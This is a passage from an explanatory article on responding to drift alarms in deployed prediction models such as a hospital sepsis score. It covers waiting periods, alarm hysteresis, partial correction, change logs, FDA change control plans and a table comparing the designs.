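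If the hospital recalibrates its model to fully cancel a chance deviation, the model stays wrong for the whole waiting period, and waiting only postpones the next alarm. But the extra readings let the team estimate the error from an average instead of a single month's reading.

Delaying a response can also cause more alarms. In Sadeghian and colleagues' test on the flight-delay data, the version that retrained after every alarm and the version that weighed costs first made the same first 27 retrainings. The cost check then delayed the next retraining by 210 flights. After that, the delayed version raised another 38 alarms, while the other raised 15. This is a single case, but it shows how much a small difference in timing can change later alarms.

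The length of the wait can depend on what went wrong. If RAR rolls back because of corrupted inputs, it blocks retraining until it has seen 200 clean cases in a row, or for 5,000 cases at most. If it rolls back because of a poor model, it waits 1,500 cases but can retrain sooner if accuracy falls very far and the data are clean.

These rules made no measurable difference on the stream designed to test them, because neither RAR nor a version with one fixed wait was blocked from retraining when the real drift arrived. The researchers then built another stream in which corruption ended 500 cases before real drift began. The version with a fixed wait of 5,000 cases was still blocked in all 30 runs, while RAR could retrain in time. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed wait. The researchers chose the timing to make the difference visible, and both versions would have been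 blocked if the drift had come 200 cases earlier.

### Separate thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm

RAR's requirement for 200 clean cases is an example of hysteresis, which makes an alarm harder to clear than to raise. Without hysteresis, a single problem near the threshold can look like several.

Suppose the hospital's true ratio is two standard deviations from normal, and the alarm threshold is set there too. The monthly reading is beyond the threshold about half the time. If the alarm clears whenever the reading drops back below the threshold, the hospital gets about three new alarms a year from one unchanged problem. If the alarm clears only when the reading is within one standard deviation of normal, the hospital gets about one and a half a year. Requiring two such readings in a row reduces this to about one new alarm every four years.

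The drawback of hysteresis is that the alarm stays on longer after a successful repair. Under the strictest of these rules, the alarm would take between three and four months on average to clear, even if the ratio returned to normal immediately. Hysteresis reduces repeated alarms only if the team treats a continuing alarm as one problem. A team that retrained every month until the alarm cleared would be tampering more than it did without hysteresis.

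### Making smaller changes

Partial correction and a dead band around the target both reduce the noise that a team copies into its model. Partial correction can also stabilize a loop in which treatment changes the outcomes.

In the sepsis example, each full retraining multiplies the score's distance from its settled value by $-k$, where $k$ is the fall in actual risk for each extra point of score. If the team moves only a fraction $G$ of the way to the retrained score, the multiplier becomes

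$$1 - G(1+k).$$

When $k = 1$, averaging the old and new scores ($G = 0.5$) stops the score from alternating between 50% and 0%. It drops from 50% to 25% in one step and stays there.

Partial correction stops the swings and the alarms, but it doesn't restore the patients' treatment. At a score of 25%, 25 of every 100 patients collapse, whereas none did at the original score of 50%. The training data still contains the contaminated outcomes, so partial correction can't replace a hold-out group.

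### Keeping a change log

To match later alarms to earlier responses, a team needs a log of when each alarm and response happened and the reason for each response. The log should also record which model version scored each case and any changes to the thresholds, reference window, label source or judge. In a hospital, it should include whether staff saw the score and what they did next.

When an alarm follows a response, the team can run the old version on the same new cases. If both versions have become less accurate, the cause is probably outside the model. If only the new version has, the response is more likely the cause. This comparison works well when predictions don't affect outcomes, as with weather forecasts. On the sepsis ward, it can mislead because the outcomes reflect treatment guided by the new version. The team can then use the log to find a period or group of patients in which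 the old version was in use.

The log has to cover alarms as well as model changes. Sadeghian and colleagues had planned to measure the time from alert to retraining, but they had saved the number of alerts and not their times. They also couldn't check whether RAR had repeated its alerts about the same problem.

### Pre-approved changes

For medical devices, a team may also need a regulator's permission to respond. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application each time.

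Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The methods section covers the data, retraining, performance tests and how updates reach users. Setting the tests in advance makes it harder to approve a hurried response just because an alarm is on.

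A plan can still pre-approve a harmful loop. Suppose it lets the hospital's supplier retrain the sepsis model every year and requires the new scores to match the latest outcomes. The score of 25% would pass, because 25% of the treated patients collapsed. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that this bias could go undetected if developers can update models without asking for approval each time. A plan could prevent this by requiring a test on hold-out patients or by specifying how to account for treatment.

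The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment don't count as one. Providers of these systems must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

### Which route each design blocks

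The table compares the designs by the three ways in which a response can lead to another alarm.

| Design | Correcting for noise | Changing the outcomes | Changing the reference, labels or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out group | No | Yes, if the group stays independent | Keeps the model's influence out of the labels |
| Causal monitoring | Limits false alarms | Yes for alarms, if its assumptions hold; retraining data stay contaminated | Can allow for a new model, but not a new judge |
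| Retraining gates | Partly | No | No |
| Canary release | Partly, by rejecting some poor models | Only if it compares outcomes between randomly assigned groups | No |
| Waiting period | Only if the team uses the extra readings | No | Yes, while old and new readings are mixed |
| Separate alarm thresholds | Reduces repeated alarms | No | No |
| Partial correction or dead band | Yes | Partial correction can stop the swings, but not the loss of treatment | No |
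| Change log | Helps to trace it | Helps to trace it | Helps to trace it |
| Pre-approved change plan | Partly, if it sets strict tests | Only if it requires untouched or adjusted outcomes | Only if it covers these changes |
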